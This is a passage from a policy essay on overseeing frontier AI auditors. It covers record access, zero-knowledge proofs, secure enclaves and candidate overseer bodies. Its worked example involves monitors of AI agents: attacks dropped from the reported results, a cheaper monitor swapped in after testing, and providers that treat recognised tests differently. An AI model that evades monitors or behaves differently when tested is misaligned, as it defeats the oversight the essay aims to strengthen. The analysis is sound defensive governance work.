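But a developer with something to hide would much prefer this result to a bad one, so the result needs consequences. The SEC generally does not accept a company's annual accounts if the auditor says it could not gather enough evidence to give an opinion. A law on AI audits could similarly treat the duty as unmet until the developer supplied the missing records. The overseer would also have to watch for auditors who protect themselves by attaching the phrase to every report, since readers would soon ignore it.

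Arbitration suits only open disagreements, because it can't begin until the auditor knows there is something to dispute. If the developer withholds the second team's records because the model is unreleased, the arbitrator can read them privately and order the developer to show them, to show a version without the model's details, or to let the auditor question the team in person. The process has to be quick, because in a five-week audit, a ruling that takes four weeks amounts to a refusal. Arbitration also adds another person who sees the secrets.

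These remedies all work much better against a developer that refuses openly than against one that stays silent. To deal with silence, the overseer needs information that did not come through the auditor, most likely from a current or former employee of the developer. Suppose a former engineer tells the overseer about the second list. If the overseer has access only to the auditor's file, asking the auditor about the list won't help, because the auditor has never heard of it. The overseer could send the auditor back with a specific request, or order a second auditor to look. Both options keep the overseer out of the developer's systems, but they take time and may warn the developer.

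### A limited right to go to the source

The alternative is to let the overseer ask the developer for the list itself. This power could be limited to cases where the overseer has a specific reason, such as a credible tip or a mismatch between two records. The overseer would check only whether the auditor had received everything relevant. It could read existing records but not test models, attack safeguards or rate the developer's risks. In this case, its staff would request the second team's records, compare them with the register in the audit file, and find the nine missing incidents.

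They could then say that the audit's conclusion no longer stands. They would judge the auditor's work separately, by whether it had made a reasonable effort to look for missing incidents. The overseer would report the three severe incidents to whichever public authority can act against the developer, without deciding how dangerous they were. In accounting, the PCAOB relies on the SEC for this, because the SEC can demand documents from listed companies. The EU's AI Office has a comparable power over developers of general-purpose models, but no US federal agency has a clear general power of this kind over frontier developers.

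Even this narrow power weakens the separation between overseeing an auditor and auditing a developer. If the overseer reports that the developer withheld nine incidents, it is making a finding about the developer, based on the developer's own records. The developer could reasonably demand a chance to reply, as it would in an audit. People might also take the overseer's silence as a sign that the developer had hidden nothing. And if the overseer had missed something in a set of records, it would be reluctant to criticise an auditor who later missed the same thing.

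The overseer could limit the damage by using different staff for source checks and inspections, publishing how often it uses the power, and stating each time which records it compared.

If the overseer acts only on tips, a developer with loyal or frightened staff has little to fear. A few random checks would reduce this problem. If six developers have two audits each per year, the overseer could pick two of the 12 audits at random for a source check, which compares the auditor's file with the developer's own. Each developer would then have about a 32% chance of at least one check in a year, and about a 68% chance over three years. The chance of discovering a hidden list would be lower, because the check would still have to look at the right records. But a developer could no longer assume it would never be checked.

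With two such checks a year, each limited to one or two sets of records, the overseer would still spend nearly all its time reviewing auditors' work. If it needed this power in most audits, the auditors would not be getting the access they need. Changing the terms of their access would then make more sense than turning the overseer into a second auditor.

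## Which parts of an audit can be verified without revealing the model?

Cryptographic methods can show that a specific test was run on a specific model and gave the reported result, without revealing the model or the test questions. An overseer could use them to check some of an auditor's work. But they only apply to the parts of an audit that a computer carries out, which are a minority of the work in an audit of a safety process.

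### Commitments and logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody can in practice construct a second file that matches. A developer that publishes a model's hash commits itself to that model without revealing it, because a different file produced later won't match the hash. The auditor can commit to its test plan in the same way.

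A hash alone may not hide a short or predictable file. If an auditor commits to a pass mark between 0 and 100, for example, the developer could hash all 101 whole numbers and see which one matches. To prevent this, the auditor adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and keeps that number secret until revealing the plan.

The hashes go into a tamper-evident log. Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry changes every later one, and anyone with a copy of a recent entry would notice. Someone other than the auditor and the developer has to keep that copy, and the overseer is the obvious candidate.

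These two tools cost almost nothing and would solve some of the problems with inspecting files. For example, KPMG's staff revised working papers after signing their opinions. If an auditor had to log the hash of its audit file on the day it signed, inspectors could detect any later change without having stored the file themselves. Confidential evidence could also stay on the developer's servers, and an inspector who arrived a year later could use its hash to check that it hadn't changed. A hash can't bring back a deleted file, however, so the overseer would have to treat a missing file as a deficiency.

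Commitments prevent the parties from later changing what they say they tested, but don't show that the test took place. The overseer needs either a mathematical proof or a signed statement from secure hardware to confirm that it did.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used. The developer's software rewrites the calculation as a very long list of equations. To prove that it divided 17 by 5 correctly, for instance, it would show that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and that the remainder is smaller than 5. The software then combines the equations into polynomials, which the verifier checks at a random point. If any equation were false, the polynomials would differ at almost every point, so a false proof would almost certainly fail. Additional random numbers hide the private values.

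Two audit systems designed in 2024 handled only small models. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a developer commits to its training data and its finished model, and proves that it trained the model on that data. An outsider can then ask a question about either, and the developer returns the answer with a proof. It cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision, to check whether a film recommender had ranked an item unfairly low. The most thorough audit, which required training the recommender twice, cost $8,456. The researchers compare this with the $13 million that a large listed company pays on average for a financial audit, but their recommender covered only 3,706 films.

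*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses cryptographic proofs to verify a model's test scores without revealing the model. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the proof for a single token took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, to produce and less than three seconds to check. A 100-token answer would need more than three days of computing in total, though several machines could work on different tokens at once.

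Proofs for much larger language models already existed. According to *DiFR* (2025), a 2024 system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving 2,000 tokens separately would take about 18 days, and *DiFR* called the approach impractical. Separate proofs may not be necessary, though, since a model can process a finished text in one pass. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) reports that proofs for a 512-token text took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. The second figure is about a sixth of zkLLM's time for a model of that size, although the measurements aren't directly comparable.

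At that speed, one machine would take about 36 hours to prove the answers to 1,000 test questions of 512 tokens each. Frontier models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. Extending the trend in *zkLLMPoT*'s measurements to a trillion parameters gives about 16 minutes per text. The more cautious assumption, that proving time grows in proportion to model size, gives nearly three hours. One machine would then need roughly 11 days to four months for the 1,000 questions. These estimates are very rough, but they suggest that a developer with many machines could prove a short question-and-answer test on a frontier model.

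Long agent sessions are much harder to verify because the steps in these proofs that need the most computation compare every token with every other. The computation for those steps grows with the square of the session's length, so a session of a million tokens would need nearly four million times as much as one of 512.

Researchers are trying to make these proofs faster. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by model layer so that many machines can work on it in parallel. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model with zkLLM. But it follows only a sampled path through the model, so it gives a weaker guarantee than zkLLM, and it reveals the weights along that path to the verifier.

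A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker or a data centre, but an overseer still has to trust the proof software and, in many systems, a one-off setup in which participants generate shared random numbers and then destroy their own contributions. More than 75 parties took part in the setup that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used, which is secure if at least one of them was honest. Both of the 2024 audit systems also reveal the model's architecture, which Anthropic does not routinely show even to METR. The proof applies to a version of the model with rounded numbers, and that version's answers may differ slightly from the original's.

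### Secure hardware

Alternatively, the test can run on a machine that neither side can look into. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the company running the data centre can't read it. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a signing key. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the list of hashes. The signed list is called an attestation.

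*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out three checks for anyone who relies on an attestation. The signature must trace back to the chip maker, the hashes must match software they trust, and the report must include a random number they have just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report. Matching hashes show that the software hasn't changed. To learn what it does, outsiders must also be able to rebuild it from public source code and get the same hash.

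*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) combines an enclave with a public log. The developer loads an encrypted model, and the auditor loads encrypted questions and test code. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that ties the hashes of these files to the result. Running the prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. Much of the difference came from using a general-purpose processor, which cost $2.61 for the same work even without an enclave.

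They also had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions in a knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, which also had room for longer inputs. An overseer would therefore need to check that an auditor who tested a compressed model did not report the results as conclusions about the full one.

Running a model inside an enclave now slows it only slightly on graphics chips with enclaves built in. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with the protection on and off. It slowed a 229-billion-parameter model by about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight, though badly configured software could lose 30–40% of its speed. As recently as April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described the lack of support for several chips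 at once as the central limitation. But Asad and Grunseid used only one machine, and the largest models need many. They also work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds.

The first trial between an AI developer and an outside evaluator took place in 2024. As Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public dataset. Agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes on a joint call, including 71 seconds of computation. OpenMined, the non-profit whose software coordinated the test, acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not protect anyone's actual secrets.

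In August 2026, Google announced a test of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model by two evaluators. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their questions. One evaluator was AVERI, the non-profit where Brundage works, which used unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. The other was Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

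Each side in such a test may also want to hide some of its code, but hidden code could copy the other side's files. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting hidden code use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google could not do this for all of its code in the pilot because removing the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

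Breaking into an enclave should require the cloud company and the chip maker to work together. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash. The pilot is therefore good evidence that two organisations can make such an arrangement work, but weaker evidence that the questions would have stayed hidden if Google had been determined to read them. Everyone who wrote the technical report works for an organisation that took part.

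Physical access is another weakness. Schnabl and colleagues expected encrypted memory to stop an attacker who can handle the machine, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that chip makers have favoured speed over resistance to physical attacks. An overseer should therefore ask where the machine is kept, because a developer that hosts the enclave in its own building has both the opportunity and a motive to tamper with it. Running the test on chips from two makers would make a false result harder to produce, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that the secrets would then leak if either chip's security failed.

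| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Model size in recent measurements | Up to 13 billion parameters (*zkLLMPoT*) | 229 billion parameters (Asad and Grunseid) |
| Added time | About two minutes per 512-token text at 13 billion parameters | About 1–3% |
| Whom or what the overseer must trust | The proof software and, often, one honest participant in the setup | The chip maker, the data centre, the enclave's software, and whoever verifies the attestation |
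| What the other side may learn | The model's architecture, in the two 2024 audit systems | Very little, unless someone breaks the hardware |

For now, secure hardware is the only practical choice for most tests of frontier models. Its main burden is staff time. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review now delay these tests more than computing does. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. With such standards, each pair of organisations might not have to negotiate everything from scratch.

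### The 80 attacks again

In the hypothetical audit of a monitor, the auditor dropped 20 of its 80 attacks and reported that the monitor had caught 90%. Since the monitor works from records of agents' sessions, the auditor could have saved its attacks as 80 transcripts and tested the monitor on them inside an enclave:

1. The developer logs a hash of the monitor, including its weights, instructions and settings. The auditor logs hashes of its test plan, its 80 transcripts and its scoring program.
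2. One of them starts the enclave, and both check its attestation before they send anything.
3. Each side uploads its files in encrypted form. The enclave hashes them and stops if any hash differs from the log.
4. The monitor reads the transcripts, and the scoring program counts how many attacks of each kind it flagged.
5. The enclave signs a statement that links the four hashes to the result, which is 19, 18, 17 and 6 out of 20 for the four kinds. The statement goes into the log.
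6. The overseer checks the signature, the hashes and the dates.

If the hardware and software are sound, the overseer can conclude that a monitor with this hash caught 60 of these 80 attacks (75%), as counted by this program, and that the auditor had fixed its plan, transcripts and scoring beforehand. If the auditor leaves out the last 20 attacks and publishes a rate of 90%, the overseer can see the mismatch without reading any transcripts, though the auditor may have a good reason for the omission.

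The result has to include the breakdown. South and colleagues warn that an overall score can hide an important failure, such as a face recognition system that works much better on white and male faces. A signed statement that the monitor caught 75% of attacks would also hide the 6 out of 20.

The overseer can't conclude that this was the only test. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found one leading developer had tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. An auditor could likewise run several tests and report only the best result. A monitor that catches 75% of attacks in the long run will catch at least 18 out of 20 about 9% of the time. An auditor who ran ten such tests, each with new attacks, would have about a 62% chance of at least one result of 90% or better. The overseer could require auditors to log every plan before testing and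 to explain any plan without a result, but a trial run outside the enclave would leave no record.

Testing on saved transcripts also leaves the software that records the sessions untested. One of the four kinds of attack used a tool that the monitor records poorly. If the auditor's transcripts included everything the agent did, the monitor would look better than it is.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

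A developer could commit to a thorough monitor, have it tested, and then run a cheaper one. South and colleagues call this a "Volkswagen scenario", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. They propose challenges, in which the overseer picks a past session and the developer must prove that the committed monitor gives the verdict recorded for it.

This shows that the committed monitor could have produced the verdict, but not that it did. Suppose a cheaper monitor handled 10% of sessions. If its verdicts always differed from the committed monitor's, 30 random challenges would have about a 96% chance of exposing the swap. If the two monitors agreed on 95% of sessions, which is more realistic, the chance would be only about 14%.

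Schnabl and colleagues propose a stronger solution, in which the live model also runs in an enclave. The enclave compares the model's hash with the audited model's hash and signs each answer. If a developer always ran its monitor this way, the overseer could check that every verdict in a sample carried a valid signature. But when an agent runs outside the monitor, there is no verdict to sign. The log would still omit the three groups of agents that the auditor never saw, and the overseer could not tell from it that they were missing.

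A developer might also treat requests differently when it recognises them as tests. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) addresses one form of this. The provider commits to a database, and the auditor retrieves entries from it without the provider learning which ones.

None of these methods can verify that the input information is true. A forged incident register can be hashed just like a real one, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that an auditor using their system must separately make sure the input data is valid. Commitments help more if the developer makes them early. If its software logged a hash of each incident as staff entered it, and a manager lowered the severity before a release, the entry would no longer match its hash, but the hashes would not reveal incidents that staff never entered.

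### How much of an audit this covers

The table divides up the 25 working days of the hypothetical five-week audit. The division is a rough guess, and it would be quite different for an audit that consisted mainly of model tests.

| Part of the audit | Days | What these methods could confirm | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the scope and designing the attacks | 8 | The auditor fixed the plan before testing | Whether these were the right attacks |
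| Running and scoring the attacks | 4 | The stated monitor gave the stated results | Whether the test resembled real use |
| Tracing alerts to staff records | 4 | The sample was random and nobody changed the records afterwards | Whether staff understood the alerts and acted sensibly |
| Checking which agents the monitor covers | 3 | The auditor worked from the list that the developer committed to | Whether the list was complete |
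| Interviews and decision records | 4 | Nobody changed the notes afterwards | Whether the answers were honest and the auditor asked the right questions |
| Writing the conclusion | 2 | The date of the final version | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence |

On this estimate, an overseer could verify nearly all of the work done in 4 of the 25 days (16%). Another 7 days (28%) were spent working with records, where the methods could confirm that nobody had tampered with the evidence or the sample. The remaining 14 days, more than half of the audit, consisted almost entirely of judgement. South and colleagues admit that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and designing the attacks took twice as long as running them.

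Random sampling is one of the easier things to verify. The developer first commits to its numbered list of 1,500 alerts. A public source of random numbers, like the kind Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use to order training data, then determines which 60 the auditor examines. Neither side can influence the choice, and the overseer can repeat the draw in seconds.

More of an audit may become verifiable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that attestation might one day show that a developer did not train on a prohibited dataset or exceed a limit on computing power, though this still needs research. Auditors are also handing more of their work to AI, and an enclave can record what an AI system did. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise documents too sensitive for the developer to share directly. An enclave could confirm that a stated model, with stated instructions,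 had processed all of them, but a person would still have to check whether the summary had left out an important message.

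## Who should oversee the auditors, and who would check the overseer?

Someone still has to judge the parts of an audit that cryptography cannot verify. As of December 2026, no organisation has both the legal power to inspect a frontier AI auditor's files and the staff to understand them. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed several candidates, including a new non-profit and the insurance industry.

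### Bodies that could demand the files

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. It would write baseline standards for auditors, check that they comply, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious violations. A government would give final approval to the standards. The main attraction is that a law could let the body demand files from an unwilling auditor, while its staff, who would not be civil servants, could earn more than government salaries. It would need to pay more because it would be recruiting the same people as the AI companies. The United States already has bodies of this kind, such as FINRA, which supervises stockbrokers, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the electricity grid.

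The non-profit needs a law, and Brundage and colleagues accept that this may take time. Until then, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reports on audit quality at least every quarter. Analysts would check, for instance, whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. They could start immediately, but they could read only what auditors publish or choose to show them.

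A government agency could oversee the auditors, and the FRONTIER AI Act would have the Department of Commerce license them. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the bill, noting that Boeing would not be left to decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem could fly. An agency also answers more directly to elected officials than a private body does. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that government cannot keep pace with the technology, so it wants government to set the safety outcomes and license private organisations to verify them.

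This argument also counts against the agency as an overseer. If officials cannot keep up with AI well enough to test it, they will struggle to notice when a private auditor's tests are poor. Kalkar and colleagues add that government bodies face salary caps, funding restrictions and political shifts. An agency could partly make up for this by hiring outside specialists for each inspection, but it would still need someone on staff who could tell whether the specialists were right.

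Accreditation is the only option already in use. In October 2024 the American accreditation body ANAB accredited A-LIGN, a cybersecurity auditor, to certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. A-LIGN (2024) had issued its first such certificate a month earlier, to the AI video company Synthesia. Governments would not have to build anything new, and accreditors already know how to read files and witness audits.

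Assurance firms are keen on this approach. Patrick Sullivan, an A-LIGN executive, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. That is probably true, but rules written around accreditation would also protect A-LIGN from newcomers. A-LIGN has another interest too, because companies it certifies get preferential access to AI insurance from its partner (A-LIGN and Armilla AI, 2025). Failing a client would therefore also deny that client an insurance benefit.

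A more basic objection is that an accreditor can confirm that an auditor followed every procedure for management systems without checking whether the auditor's attacks on a monitor were any good. Desai, whose firm sells accredited audits, concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system. Accreditors could respond by adding proficiency tests to a separate scheme for frontier audits. Kalkar and colleagues point to an existing standard, ISO/IEC 17043, for organisations that run such tests. But before accreditors could set up the scheme, someone would have to write the requirements for a frontier audit.

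### Bodies with the expertise

The case for peer review among evaluators is that people who attack monitors for a living are best able to judge such attacks. Peer review is also cheap and needs no new institution. Kalkar and colleagues cite ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering and computing degrees. It relies on expert peers, published criteria, periodic reassessment and formal appeals.

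Peer review is much harder to keep honest in a small field. Suppose there are five auditors, and each year every auditor gets a reviewer chosen at random from the other four. After three years, about three of the ten pairs will have reviewed each other, and an auditor who expects to be reviewed in return has a reason to be lenient. American accounting firms could not review their own reviewers, but some still seem to have looked for lenient ones.

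An overseer could keep most of the benefit of peer review by choosing the reviewers itself. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for disputed findings, which would go to a panel of auditors who had no part in the original work. They borrow the idea from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can order an independent review of a financial firm at the firm's expense. Peer review would give an overseer expert help, but it couldn't replace the overseer, because someone else must choose the panel and act on its opinion.

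Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, worry more about the rules that auditors follow. They argue that fixed standards for AI audits do harm, because competing standards multiply and quickly go out of date. In less than a year, for example, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to read and create images. They want a permanent board that keeps revising the standards, with developers, regulators and the public taking part.

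One of their proposed rules would require auditors to report serious failures even when the developer had already fixed them. This would make published reports a better guide to an auditor's skill.

But a standards board does not inspect audits. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, one of the models Manheim and colleagues use, writes American accounting rules and leaves inspection to the PCAOB. Frequent revision of the rules also makes it harder to tell which one an auditor broke, though the overseer could apply the version in force when the audit began. The board would supply the rules an overseer needs for its inspections, but would not do the overseeing itself.

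Researchers disagree about whether one organisation should both set standards and enforce them. Brundage and colleagues would let a single non-profit do both, while Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the roles. A combined body can learn faster, because inspectors who see three auditors make the same mistake can get the rule changed within weeks. But it may be slow to admit that its own rule caused the mistake. Because so few experts are available, a combined body is probably the better way to start, as long as a separate research institute tests whether the required methods work.

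### Insurers with their own money at stake

Under most American proposals for IVOs, the developer would choose and pay the organisation that certifies it. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes this as a conflict of interest and suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that relied on a careless auditor would charge too little and then have to pay the claims. Even an unsupervised insurer would therefore have a financial reason to judge auditors well.

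Insurers might also pay for safety measures that benefit everyone. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of fireproofing, which protects the neighbours as well as the owner. A single owner has too little reason to pay for it, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains from every fire prevented. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers could gain from research into better audits.

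CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes the main obstacle, which is that insurers cannot see which AI models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such claims. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk altogether, and Tech Policy Press reports that companies including AIG and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI mistakes. These examples mostly concern businesses that use AI. An insurer would have more leverage over a frontier developer that could not legally operate without cover, because it could refuse to insure the developer until it had seen the audit file.

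Insurance is weakest for the largest disasters, because an insurer cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that causes $100 billion of damage, and the insurer has $5 billion. Better auditing that halved the risk would be worth about $500 million a year to society, but only about $25 million to the insurer.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) suggests an insurance mandate that concentrates on catastrophic risks and encourages developers to form a specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). The mandate would also bar pure captives (insurers owned by the one company they cover). In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' accidents and so would want the others' audits to be strict, but the developers might also quietly agree to go easy on one another. Trout has an email address at the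 Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, but states that the company did not fund the research. Brundage and colleagues are more sceptical about insuring catastrophic risks, and think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

### The proposals compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has tried most of these arrangements on frontier AI.

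| Proposed overseer | Power to obtain files | Expertise | Independence | Cost and who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit with legal powers | Strong, once there is a law | High if it pays well | Depends on who appoints its board and sets its budget | Moderate; fees on developers |
| Government agency | Strong under a licensing law | Limited by public pay | Little need for industry money, but exposed to politics | Moderate; taxes or licence fees |
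| Accreditation body | Good, but only over auditors that seek accreditation | Strong on procedure, weak on frontier AI | Earns fees from the firms it checks | Low; auditors |
| Peer review | Only by agreement | Very high | Weak, since reviewers are often rivals or friends | Low; auditors' time |
| Standards board | None | High if experts join | Developers help to write the rules | Low; public or shared funding |
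| Liability insurer | Can make access a condition of cover | Would have to build it | Has its own money at stake, up to a limit | Possibly high; developers' premiums |

The non-profit looks best overall because it is the option most likely to have both the power to get the file and staff who can understand it. Money should not be a serious obstacle. Ten inspectors at $500,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $5 million a year, or about $830,000 for each of six developers. By comparison, Anthropic's planned investment in its arrangement with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year. Finding ten suitable inspectors with no ties to the people they inspect would be much harder than paying them.

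### Who approves the auditors, and who hires them

Even if an overseer inspects auditors well, each developer could still hire the most lenient auditor that passes inspection. Kalkar and colleagues therefore divide the work between two bodies. A designation and oversight body approves auditors and reviews their work, while a separately governed fund administrator collects fees from developers, assigns an auditor to each audit and pays that auditor. In Gujarat's pollution audits, random assignment of auditors and payment from a central pool were part of a package of reforms that sharply reduced false reports.

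Suppose five auditors have approval to assess how developers monitor their AI agents, and one developer needs such an audit. Each auditor submits a plan and a price. A committee rejects technically weak plans and compares prices only among the rest. If several auditors qualify, the committee rotates the work among them or holds a competition. The developer can object if an auditor has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot choose the auditor.

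The administrator pays the auditor in stages, for example when the auditor delivers evidence that an inspector could examine. Payment does not rise if the result is favourable. It also does not rise with the number of failures found, because that would encourage the auditor to exaggerate. Part of the fund goes into a reserve for repeating audits and responding to incidents, and neither the developer nor the original auditor can veto that work.

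Kalkar and colleagues would keep the audit findings from the administrator, because knowing them might affect which auditors it hires. They also want the administrator to favour auditors that did well in the overseer's reviews. Both are possible if the overseer sends the administrator only a grade for each audit.

The overseer would not conduct evaluations, because doing so would create a conflict of interest. If it had found in its own tests that a developer's monitor was sound, and an auditor later reported a serious weakness, the overseer would have to judge a report that contradicted its own. Auditors would also soon learn that agreeing with the overseer was the safest way to pass an inspection, and an audit that only repeats the overseer's findings adds nothing. The drawback is that inspectors who never do audits lose touch with the work. They could keep up by watching audits and by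 spending time at universities or research institutes between inspections.

The proposal has two weak points. Kalkar and colleagues place the fund under the overseer, though with its own governance, so when the overseer criticises an audit, it also criticises a choice made by its own fund. Fully separating the two bodies would avoid this. The fund would also become every auditor's main customer, so auditors might start to worry about offending the committee instead of developers. Published assignment rules and a right of appeal would help.

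Like the PCAOB-style non-profit, a compulsory fund needs legislation. Anthropic has said it favours pooled or government funding in the long term, so a voluntary fund might come first. Meta similarly put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, but the board still depends on Meta for any further money. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, may be a better model, because the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly and committees independent of both evaluate its projects.

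### Who might capture the overseer

Regulators sometimes come to serve the interests of those they regulate, which economists call capture. AI companies can influence an overseer by offering its staff better jobs or by shaping the rules before it exists. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the companies at the White House agreed to meet regularly to set best practices for the industry. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Auditors under such a law would have less reason to look for smaller failures.

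Auditors could capture the overseer too, since they would gain from lenient inspections and from entry rules that keep out competitors. Brundage and colleagues want a substantial part of the board to come from outside both AI and auditing.

The small pool of experts makes independent oversight difficult. Four of the eight people who wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also contributed to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues. That proposal also has three contributors from METR and two from Apollo Research, which both evaluate AI models and so could be subject to the overseer. Others work for Fathom and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which both help fund Brundage's institute, AVERI, according to Fortune (2026). AVERI also takes donations from non-executive employees of frontier AI companies and has itself evaluated a Google model. These ties don't make the proposal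 wrong, and anyone designing an overseer should consult experienced auditors. But if these organisations also supplied most of the overseer's staff, inspectors would often be judging friends and former colleagues.

They might also share the auditors' beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues worry that current evaluators mostly come from one ideological camp and pay too much attention to catastrophic risk. Eastland writes that Trump administration officials, for a related reason, distrusted evaluators with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to calculate how to do the most good and generally favour slowing AI development. Those ties had threatened to make outside evaluators unacceptable to Trump.

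An overseer whose staff all come from one camp may fail to question the assumptions they share. A government hostile to that camp could refuse licences to some of the most capable auditors because of what they believe. Kalkar and colleagues sensibly suggest that evaluators may have views about AI as long as those views do not determine their findings in advance. To check for such bias, the overseer could give the same audit file to two inspectors with different views and have each reach a decision before they discuss it. If one camp's inspectors were consistently more lenient with certain auditors, the overseer would have evidence of bias.

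Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, to reduce any single government's influence. The United States would probably be reluctant to let foreign governments choose people who could read American developers' secrets. Governments could more easily endorse the same standards while each kept its own inspectors.

### The fight over the PCAOB

Lawmakers can threaten an overseer's survival, as they recently did with the PCAOB, the model for Brundage and colleagues' non-profit. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have cut off the board's funding and moved its work to the SEC, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. Republican senators claimed that the merger would save about $771 million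 over ten years, as CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee* reports.

The change was defensible, since the SEC already supervised the board and could punish auditors itself. But the SEC had asked for only $100 million to take over the work of a board with a budget of about $400 million, although the SEC's chair expected to request more, according to The Trusted Professional. Inspections might well have become rarer or shallower. In June the Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, ruled that the provision did not qualify for the budget procedure, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority. The board therefore survived without a Senate vote on whether to keep it.

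A government can weaken an overseer without abolishing it. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five board members and must approve its standards and budget, according to Thomson Reuters (2025). In December 2024 the accounting professor Robert Pawlewicz told CFO Dive that the incoming administration could make the board ineffective without destroying it. The SEC has since replaced most of the board, and the PCAOB's budget has shrunk. In 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. It also planned to close its investor advocate's office, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

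Each step may have had a good reason, and a smaller board could still inspect well. But the people who rely on audits have lost an advocate inside the overseer, and the largest firms may face one fewer check.

Lawmakers could give an AI overseer more protection by fixing its fees in law and appointing its board members for staggered terms, but they could not make it fully independent of the government. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the US Supreme Court struck down rules that made PCAOB members very hard to remove, holding that the president needs some control over officials who enforce the law. Too much protection would also be unwise because, if developers captured the overseer, an elected government would need a way to replace its leaders.

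### Where the chain ends

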